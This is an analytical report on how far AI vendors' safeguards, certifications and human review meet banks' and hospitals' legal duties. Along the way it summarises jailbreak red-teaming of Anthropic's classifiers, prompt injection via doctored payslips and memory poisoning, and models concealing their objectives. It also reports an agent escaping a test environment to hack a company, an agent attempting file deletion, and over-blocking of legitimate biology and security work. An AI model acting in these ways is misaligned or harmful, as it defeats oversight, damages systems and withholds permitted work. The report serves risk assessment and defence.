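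Anthropic is more candid about limits in its prospectus than on the sales pages, probably because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". This matters to a bank that relies on the vendor's safety tests, because the tests could become less informative as the models improve. Anthropic also warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so a vendor's promise to compensate its customers could be worth little after one.

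Lawyers draft the risk warnings in a prospectus defensively, so a risk that appears there isn't necessarily a likely one. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic instead downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

A reputation for safety can also cost a company money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects its stance might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Some critics think the reputation is undeserved. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announced in November that a research and advocacy group had signed a statement attacking the company's safety branding. The signatories object to Anthropic's attempt to build AI that improves itself, an objection that has little bearing on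 whether a bank's logs are adequate.

Customers want safeguards that interrupt their work less. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned in September that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic said its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions. This would help a hospital if the old filters mostly interrupted ordinary clinical questions. But interventions would also fall if the filters had become less strict, so a buyer needs to know how many harmful requests now get through.

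### What the certificates cover

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, judged against criteria from the US accountants' professional body. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". For a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the kind Anthropic holds, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the company and check that each lost access to its systems on time.

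A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion and a list of exceptions, so the bank has to read it rather than treat it as a certificate. The vendor may have left its own suppliers out of scope. The report also usually lists controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate, such as closing the accounts of their former staff. If the bank doesn't operate these controls, the auditor's opinion doesn't fully apply to its use of the service.

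A model that misjudges borrowers could pass an audit of processing integrity, even though the audit covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate and timely. The auditor judges this against the vendor's own objectives for the service, for example that every request gets a response and that no customer receives another's data. A vendor has no objective about which applicants a particular bank should lend to.

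To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier checks that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. The company sets its own objectives, and the standard has no minimum accuracy requirement, so two vendors could both hold the certificate even if one's model misread payslips five times as often as the other's. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not one of the harmonised European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

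FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. A private bank can treat FedRAMP authorisation as further evidence of good security, but it doesn't directly satisfy any of the bank's duties. Authorisation also doesn't guarantee that agencies will use a service. In February President Trump announced that he had ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology, after the company declined to permit every legal use of its models, such as mass surveillance inside the US. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply-chain risk", but that a divided appeals panel then upheld the label and the company has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

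So none of the three measures how well a model does a bank's or a clinic's work, and vendors are sometimes unclear about this. On its finance page, Anthropic writes that it holds SOC 2 Type II and other certifications "so your team can verify the work before acting on it". These certifications don't help a team verify a valuation, because the SOC 2 auditor never saw the valuation. An analyst verifies it by tracing its figures to the accounts and questioning its assumptions.

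### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the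 access the same day, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The company said the AI agents did not reach source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude.

If Anthropic's account is right, the intrusion did not expose loan files that a bank had sent to Claude. It may have exposed the names of the bank employees who manage the contract, which a criminal could use to write a convincing fake email from the vendor. The episode also shows that a buyer can conclude little from the existence of a SOC 2 report, because security controls can work as designed over the audit period and still leave a way in, especially through another company's software. The same-day response counts in Anthropic's favour, since the audit covers detecting and closing intrusions. A careful bank would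 ask whether the report covered the affected systems and what the vendor has changed since.

### The safeguards set against the duties

The table compares each safeguard with duties it is meant to help meet. No regulator has ruled on these pairings, so the verdicts are interpretations of the rules.

| Safeguard or certificate | Duty | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filters | EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Met, if they work reliably | The rule forbids an output, and filters can block it |
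| Refusal training and filters | Resistance to hidden instructions | Partly met | They stop some attacks, but the deployer must also limit what the agent can do |
| Refusal training and filters | Accurate and fair lending decisions | Not addressed | An unfair recommendation looks like any other |
| Source-linked answers | Checking accuracy | Partly met | Staff can trace a figure, but a link can't reveal a missing one |
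| Source-linked answers | Giving applicants the true reasons for refusal | Not addressed | A link identifies the source of a fact, not its effect on the decision |
| Audit logs | Record-keeping | Partly met | The deployer must also log its scorecard's output and the officer's decision |
| No training on customer data | Data protection and confidentiality | Partly met | The vendor may still store the data |
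| Health-privacy contract | HIPAA's contract requirement | Met | The hospital must still assess its own security risks |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Due diligence on the vendor's security | Partly met | The answer depends on scope, exceptions and the customer's own controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Due diligence on the vendor's governance | Partly met | It covers the vendor's processes, not the product's results |
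| FedRAMP | Security checks for federal agencies | Met | Private banks and hospitals have no matching duty |
| Published safety tests | Understanding the model's limits | Partly met | The tests concentrate on severe misuse and general abilities |
| All of the above | Validation for the intended use | Not addressed | The tests need the deployer's cases, customers and procedures |
| All of the above | Clinical evidence for a medical device | Not addressed | The FDA reviews the finished device |
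| All of the above | A proven failure rate for a safety function | Not addressed | No vendor test comes close to the running time required |

Source links are probably the most useful of these safeguards to a loan officer, because they let the officer check claims that sound right. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) notes that a model's output may capture the trend but badly misinterpret the details, especially financial figures. For example, a memo might correctly report that sales rose but take the amount from the parent company's accounts. An officer who opens the link can catch that error. But if a memo contains 60 figures, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^60, or about 30%. The officer therefore has to open most of the links, and even then might not notice that the memo leaves out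 a missed loan payment.

A vendor that promises not to train on a hospital's records can still keep copies for a period, for example to investigate abuse. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Fable, a recent Claude model, and notes that Anthropic discusses it in the prospectus. A hospital therefore needs to know how long the vendor keeps its data, who can read it, and whether either depends on the model the hospital picks.

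A vendor's safety tests may be more relevant to a bank than the bank expects. Anthropic's main safety policy focuses on catastrophic risks, such as help with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the company also studies discrimination. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 2, on 70 kinds of decision, including loan approvals, and varied the age, sex and race of the invented people involved. The model favoured or disfavoured certain groups in some settings, and the researchers greatly reduced the effect by changing the instructions in the prompt. A bank writes the prompt for its own loan agent, so it decides whether to use this remedy and has to test whether it works.

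### Bloomberg's test of general-purpose filters

Filters can work as designed and still not meet a financial firm's needs. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how large this gap can be. Most of the researchers worked at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software and so has an interest in finance-specific tools.

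They first listed 14 categories of risky content for investment firms, brokers and the companies that supply them with technology. Some, such as offensive language and personal data, would appear on any list, but others are specific to finance. "Financial services misconduct" includes market manipulation, bribery and the use of information that is not yet public. "Financial services impartiality" covers advice on what to buy and help with choosing a broker. Two more categories can be adapted to local law and to the particular product.

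The categories matter because the same question can be harmless in one product and a legal problem in another. A user might ask "Should I buy SPY today?", referring to a fund that tracks the US stock market. A general chatbot can reasonably answer with a disclaimer, but a data company that answers might be giving investment advice, which could bring it under rules for advisers. Conversely, a general-purpose filter might treat child labour as a sensitive topic, although an analyst may need to ask whether a company has used it.

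Bloomberg's data came from four exercises in which staff tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained people labelled most of the questions and answers, and the majority label was final. The labelled data included 5,898 unsafe questions and 772 unsafe answers, along with thousands of safe ones. The researchers tested four downloadable filters on this data: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each filter first with its standard instructions and then with instructions that also described the financial categories. They also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag.

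| Filter | Unsafe questions missed, standard instructions | Unsafe answers missed, standard instructions | Unsafe questions missed, expanded instructions | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged, expanded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 93% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 88% | 77% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 83% | 89% | 78% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 98% | 65% | 32.8% |

With standard instructions, the filters missed between 59% (Llama Guard 3 on personal data) and 100% of the questions involving trades, investment advice, personal data or confidential information, depending on the filter and the category. The best filter in each category missed 68% of the questions about trades or advice, 86% of those involving confidential information and 57% of those about misconduct. Expanding the instructions didn't solve the problem. ShieldGemma improved the most, but it then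 flagged 213 of the 649 ordinary questions.

False alarms matter because real violations are rare. Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions a day and 10 of them break the rules. At the measured rates, Llama Guard 3 with standard instructions would catch about two of the ten and wrongly flag about 20 ordinary questions, which a compliance officer could review in a morning. ShieldGemma with expanded instructions would catch three or four and wrongly flag nearly 3,300.

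The study has limits as evidence against vendors. It did not test the protections built into Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, which may perform much better than small downloadable filters from 2024 and earlier. The filters were not designed to catch investment advice, so many of the misses occurred because the researchers used them outside their intended purpose, not because they malfunctioned. The researchers used Llama Guard against hidden instructions and similar attacks, although Meta had released a separate filter for that purpose. More than half of the questions were unsafe, but only 772 of the 7,340 recorded answers were, so other parts of the systems must have prevented many bad answers. The researchers also left out consumer lending, and the results can't be used to determine how a filter would affect the loan agent.

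The mismatch is only part of the explanation. Llama Guard 3's developers reported a score of 0.94 on their own test, where 1 means that a filter catches every violation and raises no false alarms. On the Bloomberg category closest to its original purpose, which covers topics such as violence, weapons and self-harm, it scored 0.34. Newer filters may adapt better. In October 2025 OpenAI released one that reads a policy written by the customer, so a bank could describe its own rules. The bank would still need examples of violations to test the filter, and people who understand the rules to label them.

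### What the deployer can't inspect

Supervisors hold a bank responsible for a model it buys, but the bank usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Vendors keep the weights and training data secret to protect their business and to make theft or misuse harder. Validators can still learn a lot by running thousands of test applications, but they can't easily tell whether the model saw similar cases in training, or why a filter blocked one application and passed another. The vendor's monitoring may also flag their adversarial tests as real attacks, so the bank should get written permission before testing.

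A bank is further removed from the model's developer when it buys through another company. FIS, which supplies software to thousands of financial institutions, says on Anthropic's finance page that it is building a Claude-based agent for money-laundering investigations, with credit decisions to follow, and that its clients "won't need to build this infrastructure themselves". A small bank could get a much better tool than it could afford alone. But the bank would contract with FIS, and FIS with Anthropic, so the bank might have to ask FIS for Anthropic's test results.

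Vendors reply that responsibility is shared. Microsoft, for instance, divides an AI product into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use it. The vendor is responsible for more of these layers when it sells a finished assistant than when it sells access to a model, but the customer always remains responsible for how its staff use the product. This division is sensible because a vendor can't test a lending policy it has never seen. It is weakest when a fault involves both the vendor's and the customer's parts of the system. If a filter deletes part of a payslip because it resembles an attack, and the agent then underestimates the applicant's income, the filter and the agent may each have passed their own tests. The bank has to test them together, because it is the only party with both the finished system and the duty to do so.

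### Updates the deployer didn't choose

A vendor's update can immediately make the bank's test results out of date. The usual solution is version pinning, in which the customer requests a specific dated version of a model and keeps getting it. This solves much of the problem until the vendor retires that version.

Suppose a vendor releases a version every six months and retires each one a year after release, and a bank needs four months to validate a version. If the bank starts validating each version two months after release, it can use that version for six months before it is retired. Its validators would spend eight months of every year on replacements. The bank also needs to know the retirement date well in advance. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice, so a bank that waited for the notice before validating a replacement could lose its current version two months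 before the new one was ready.

Vendors may still change the filters around a model after a customer has pinned the model's version, because they need to update filters quickly when they discover an attack. Axios reports that Anthropic's safeguards can route a request to a more restricted response, so a filter update can change the answer a doctor receives even though the model is the same. A hospital can watch for this by running the same few hundred questions every day and investigating when the answers shift.

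A hospital or waterworks could instead run a fixed copy of a downloadable model on its own hardware. This would keep the model stable and, for a hospital, keep patient data in the building. But the operator would lose some of the safeguards that the compliance argument relies on, and would have to supply its own filters and monitoring.

Vendors also offer to help customers test the product in their own setting, which is the right way to fill most of the gaps marked "not addressed" in the table. Anthropic provides a team for financial firms and works with consultancies including Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC. They can help a bank design tests, collect difficult cases and compare versions. But a firm that installs the agent has a stake in its success, and the bank's validators are supposed to be independent of the people who built it, so the bank needs someone else to decide whether the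 agent passed.

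## How well do the safeguards hold up in use?

Vendors rely mainly on refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and the routing of sensitive requests to weaker models. They have put much of their effort into preventing catastrophic misuse, but regulated firms have more ordinary worries: wrong answers, leaked data and agents that act without permission.

### How the safeguards work

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, the vendor trains it further, rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests and for giving helpful answers to harmless ones that sound dangerous. This covers the widest range of harms, from weapons to fraud and self-harm. But the model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so an unusually worded request can still get an answer that the model would normally withhold.

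Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of the model. Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover weapons and hacking. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about allowed and forbidden content, and trains the classifier on artificial conversations based on it. The classifier scores each conversation, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". An attacker who narrowly evades the block should then reach only harmless material.

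Account monitoring detects misuse after the event and works best against organised or repeated misuse. The vendor looks for patterns across many requests, such as a user asking for the steps of an attack one at a time, and can suspend the account. This is one reason vendors store conversations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that everyone who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at launch had to accept 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs.

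Anthropic introduced routing on a large scale with Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it, and the user sees a notice. This is meant to keep attackers from using the strongest model's unusual abilities while still giving other users an answer. According to Anthropic's help page, the checks run on every request, and some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from either model.

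### The 1,700-hour test

The strongest published evidence for classifiers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, all at Anthropic, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a subject. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

An earlier system checked questions and answers separately, and an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. The new one reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Doing this for all traffic would be expensive, so the researchers put a cheap check, called a linear probe, in front. As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, *a*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds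 up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *a*, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe also smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger a block. In use, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. For those conversations, the final score weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

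The researchers then paid outsiders to attack this system and three others. Each attacker tried to find one technique that worked on eight weapons questions. The researchers recorded a serious flaw if a technique got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and a universal break if it did this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal breaks | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 |
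|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| The same, with a smaller classifier in front | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Final version, with the probe in front | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

An earlier published version of the classifiers added 23% to the cost of running a model. If the comparison system added about as much, the final version adds less than 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of requests.

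The gain in security is less certain. At the earlier system's rate of 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. They would turn up 1.1 universal breaks on average, with about a one in three chance of none. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which favors the newer system, because an attacker who finds a promising approach will try many variations of it. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

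Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version with the tools they had and found no universal break. But they didn't find one in the previous version either, and Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 3/*n* rule, which turns a medical chatbot's safe conversations into a failure rate, can't be used on this result. It needs trials drawn at random from real use, whereas an attacker looks for the one input that works.

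Making attacks harder still has value, because some techniques that got past the older filters also made the model less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, one technique cut accuracy from 74% to 32% and another cut it to 49%. However, all eight target questions in the attacks were about weapons, so a bank can't use the results to judge the risk from hidden text in a payslip.

### What outside testers found

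Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks. Its method succeeded against an OpenAI classifier and against Anthropic's classifiers, which humans had earlier attacked for 3,700 hours with only one complete success. Those hours were spent on an earlier generation, so this is only indirect evidence about the final version in the table. But hours of human effort are a much less reassuring measure when software can keep searching without a break.

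The institute's testers have generally found that safeguards are improving but can still be broken. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) covers a report in which every system tested had weaknesses, although the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) describes how the institute's team got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The team reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them.

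How well a model's safeguards resist attack depends heavily on the kind of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads that team, reported that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, and Davies concluded that security comes from investment rather than greater capability. A bank therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist attack better, or that strong safeguards against biological misuse extend to fraud.

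How well safeguards hold up also depends on the vendor. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the group found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of jailbreaking differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. A cost of $14,000 would deter a curious amateur, but probably not a gang that expected to steal millions.

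Fable 5's safeguards have had one well-known lapse. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and on 12 June, three days after launch, the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had reached only the safety margin. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. That figure is for a method Anthropic already knew about, and the next attacker will probably use a different one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

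### Wrong answers

None of these safeguards checks whether a diagnosis or a valuation is right. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A content filter is unlikely to catch omissions, because it looks for harmful text in what the model wrote. The best models were still safer than the generalist doctors in the study.

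For their *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard and colleagues (2025) wrote 537 questions of the kind a financial analyst answers from company filings. The best model they tested answered 46.8% correctly. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so neither study gives the error rate of a product on sale today. Error rates also vary widely with the task, so a deployer needs a current error rate for its own task, which vendors' jailbreak tests don't provide.

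### Prompt injection and unauthorised actions

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's payslip as one stream of text. Vendors train models to prioritize the bank's instructions, but this too is a learned tendency. Ordinary software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but engineers have no equally reliable way to do that inside a language model.

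*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The violations included unauthorised access to data and illicit financial transactions, and most types took only 10 to 100 attempts. Newer models do better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against its browser agent running a new model with extra safeguards, which it said was still a meaningful risk.

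Safeguards that stop most attacks protect a bank less than they might seem to, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose they stop 99% of doctored payslips and a gang submits 200 different ones, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The gang can then reuse whatever worked. An attacker may also tamper with the information an agent stores for later use, which the Financial Stability Board's June draft calls memory poisoning. A false note about how to treat one employer's payslips could affect every later applicant who works there.

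The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent is able to do. When the life insurer's testers manipulated its agents, one tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT, so whatever training and filters its model had did not stop the attempt. The insurer would lose data if the agent had permission to delete files; otherwise, the attempt would only leave a worrying entry in a log. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats an agent's access and the controls around its actions as part of the risk, along with the model's capability.

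The Financial Stability Board warns that even an agent doing unimportant work may have access to a lot of sensitive data. It suggests giving each agent the minimum access it needs, requiring approval for transactions above a set value, and keeping agents from using payment systems directly. The deployer applies these controls, and unlike the vendor's training, they still work when an attacker has manipulated the model.

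Agents have also exceeded their permissions with no attacker involved. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. These incidents suggest that even expert organisations can fail to contain an agent, but they are poor evidence of how often a loan agent would misbehave, because they happened in tests of hacking ability.

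In a draft, the Financial Stability Board advised firms to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls to them. The Board dropped that advice from the final version, The Express Tribune reports, and warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of applications by Friday might approve them all, which an employee would know not to do.

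### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal only partly agreed that the hack was an AI failure. He said the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the thieves needed no AI for the other steps. On this account, the AI risk came from Binance's own tool rather than from any AI the attackers had.

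If an employee's stolen password would have given the thieves the same access, the tool mainly saved them time, but it may have been decisive if it could reach systems that no single employee could. A bank can apply the same test to its own agents by listing what each one can reach and asking whether it would give any one employee that much access. A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions would not help, because instructions to move money or fetch a password can look like routine work.

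### Whether good behaviour carries over to new settings

Vendors also use alignment training, which aims to make a model honest, careful and faithful to its developers' intentions whatever the task. A vendor can't train for every situation an agent will meet in a bank or a hospital, so the value of this training depends on how well it works in situations it didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that some safety training given to older Claude models carried over to very different tasks. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases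 like those in the test improved the score, but separate audits found no similar improvement.

A high score in a vendor's safety report may mean that the model behaves well, or that the vendor trained it on similar questions. A bank's validators can ask the vendor which, and can write test cases that the vendor has never seen.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since a few methods may carry over well while most do not. Lindsey's assessment is more recent and covers more kinds of training, and a fictional dilemma differs greatly from a loan file. For now, a deployer would be unwise to rely on good behaviour in any setting where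 nobody has tested it.

### False refusals and changed systems

Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. At a rate of 0.05% across all traffic, false alarms are rare overall, but they fall mostly on people who ask about germs, poisons or software flaws. A toxicology unit or a bank's security team might see them daily, while a mortgage department might never see one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, which removed most of the biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure for how many it misses. Fable 5 continued to pass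 questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional drug researchers still couldn't rely on it.

Security staff had a similar problem. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The safeguards also block searches for software vulnerabilities, because a defender trying to fix a flaw may ask the same question as an attacker trying to exploit it. A bank's developers might therefore get help from a weaker model when they try to fix a vulnerability.

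Routing also makes validation harder, because a bank or hospital may test one model and get answers from another. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, puts the fallback rate at launch below 5%. Even at a 1% rate, a clinical agent that sends 30 requests per patient would get at least one answer from the weaker model for about 26% of patients (1 − 0.99^30). Those may also be the patients with infections or poisonings, for whom the hospital might most want the stronger model.

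*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several testing organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because of the storage rule. A hospital can reduce the problem by logging which model gave each answer and testing the fallback model separately. It would have to repeat those tests when the fallback changes, as happened with biology questions, which by August were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

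Logging works only if the vendor discloses the switch. The blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, invisible to users, that made its answers less effective when someone asked for help developing frontier language models. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that Anthropic called this the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced it two days after launch with a visible fallback and a reason code that software can record. Few banks build frontier models, so it probably affected very few of them. But if a vendor did the same to credit questions, a bank's validators would see the error rate rise and have no way to find out why.

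A dispute over safeguards can also make a model unavailable to all its users. After the export controls of 12 June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. A bank whose loan agent depended on the model would have had to spend nearly three weeks using its manual procedure or a second model it had already tested.

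## Does human review catch what the safeguards miss?

Built-in safeguards miss some wrong answers, omissions and attacks, so regulators generally want a person to check what gets through. The EU AI Act, the FDA's discussion paper and the guidance from CISA and its partners all emphasize human oversight. The Financial Stability Board's June draft also lists closer human oversight among the controls that can compensate when a system performs poorly in tests or nobody can fully explain it, though it adds that such controls may be only a temporary fix.

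### What a reviewer needs

The Board calls oversight meaningful only if the reviewer has the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in health care, cites similar conditions and adds that reviewers need enough mental room to think.

The bank's loan officer needs enough time to check each recommendation. If she must clear 60 in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, which may not be enough to read the payslips. She also needs information that didn't pass through the agent, because if the agent misread the applicant's income, its summary will agree with its wrong recommendation. She must be able to assess a loan without help, and her manager mustn't mark her down for slowing the queue. Errors also have to turn up often enough to keep her looking for them.

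When these conditions fail, the likely result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when the officer refuses an applicant because the agent misread a payslip. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a missed loan payment that the agent left out of its memo.

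### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

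Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial's main purpose was to check that AI didn't make the rate substantially worse, and the result met that standard. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

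Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have shown up before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

The trial tested an image-reading system that did one task, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. Several conditions for good review were present. The radiologists were specialists who looked at the original image, not an AI-written summary, and the AI saved them time. It probably also helped them stay vigilant, because the images it sent to two readers were more likely to contain cancer. A loan officer who reads an agent's memo has few of these advantages. The trial also compared two ways of working, so its results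 don't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

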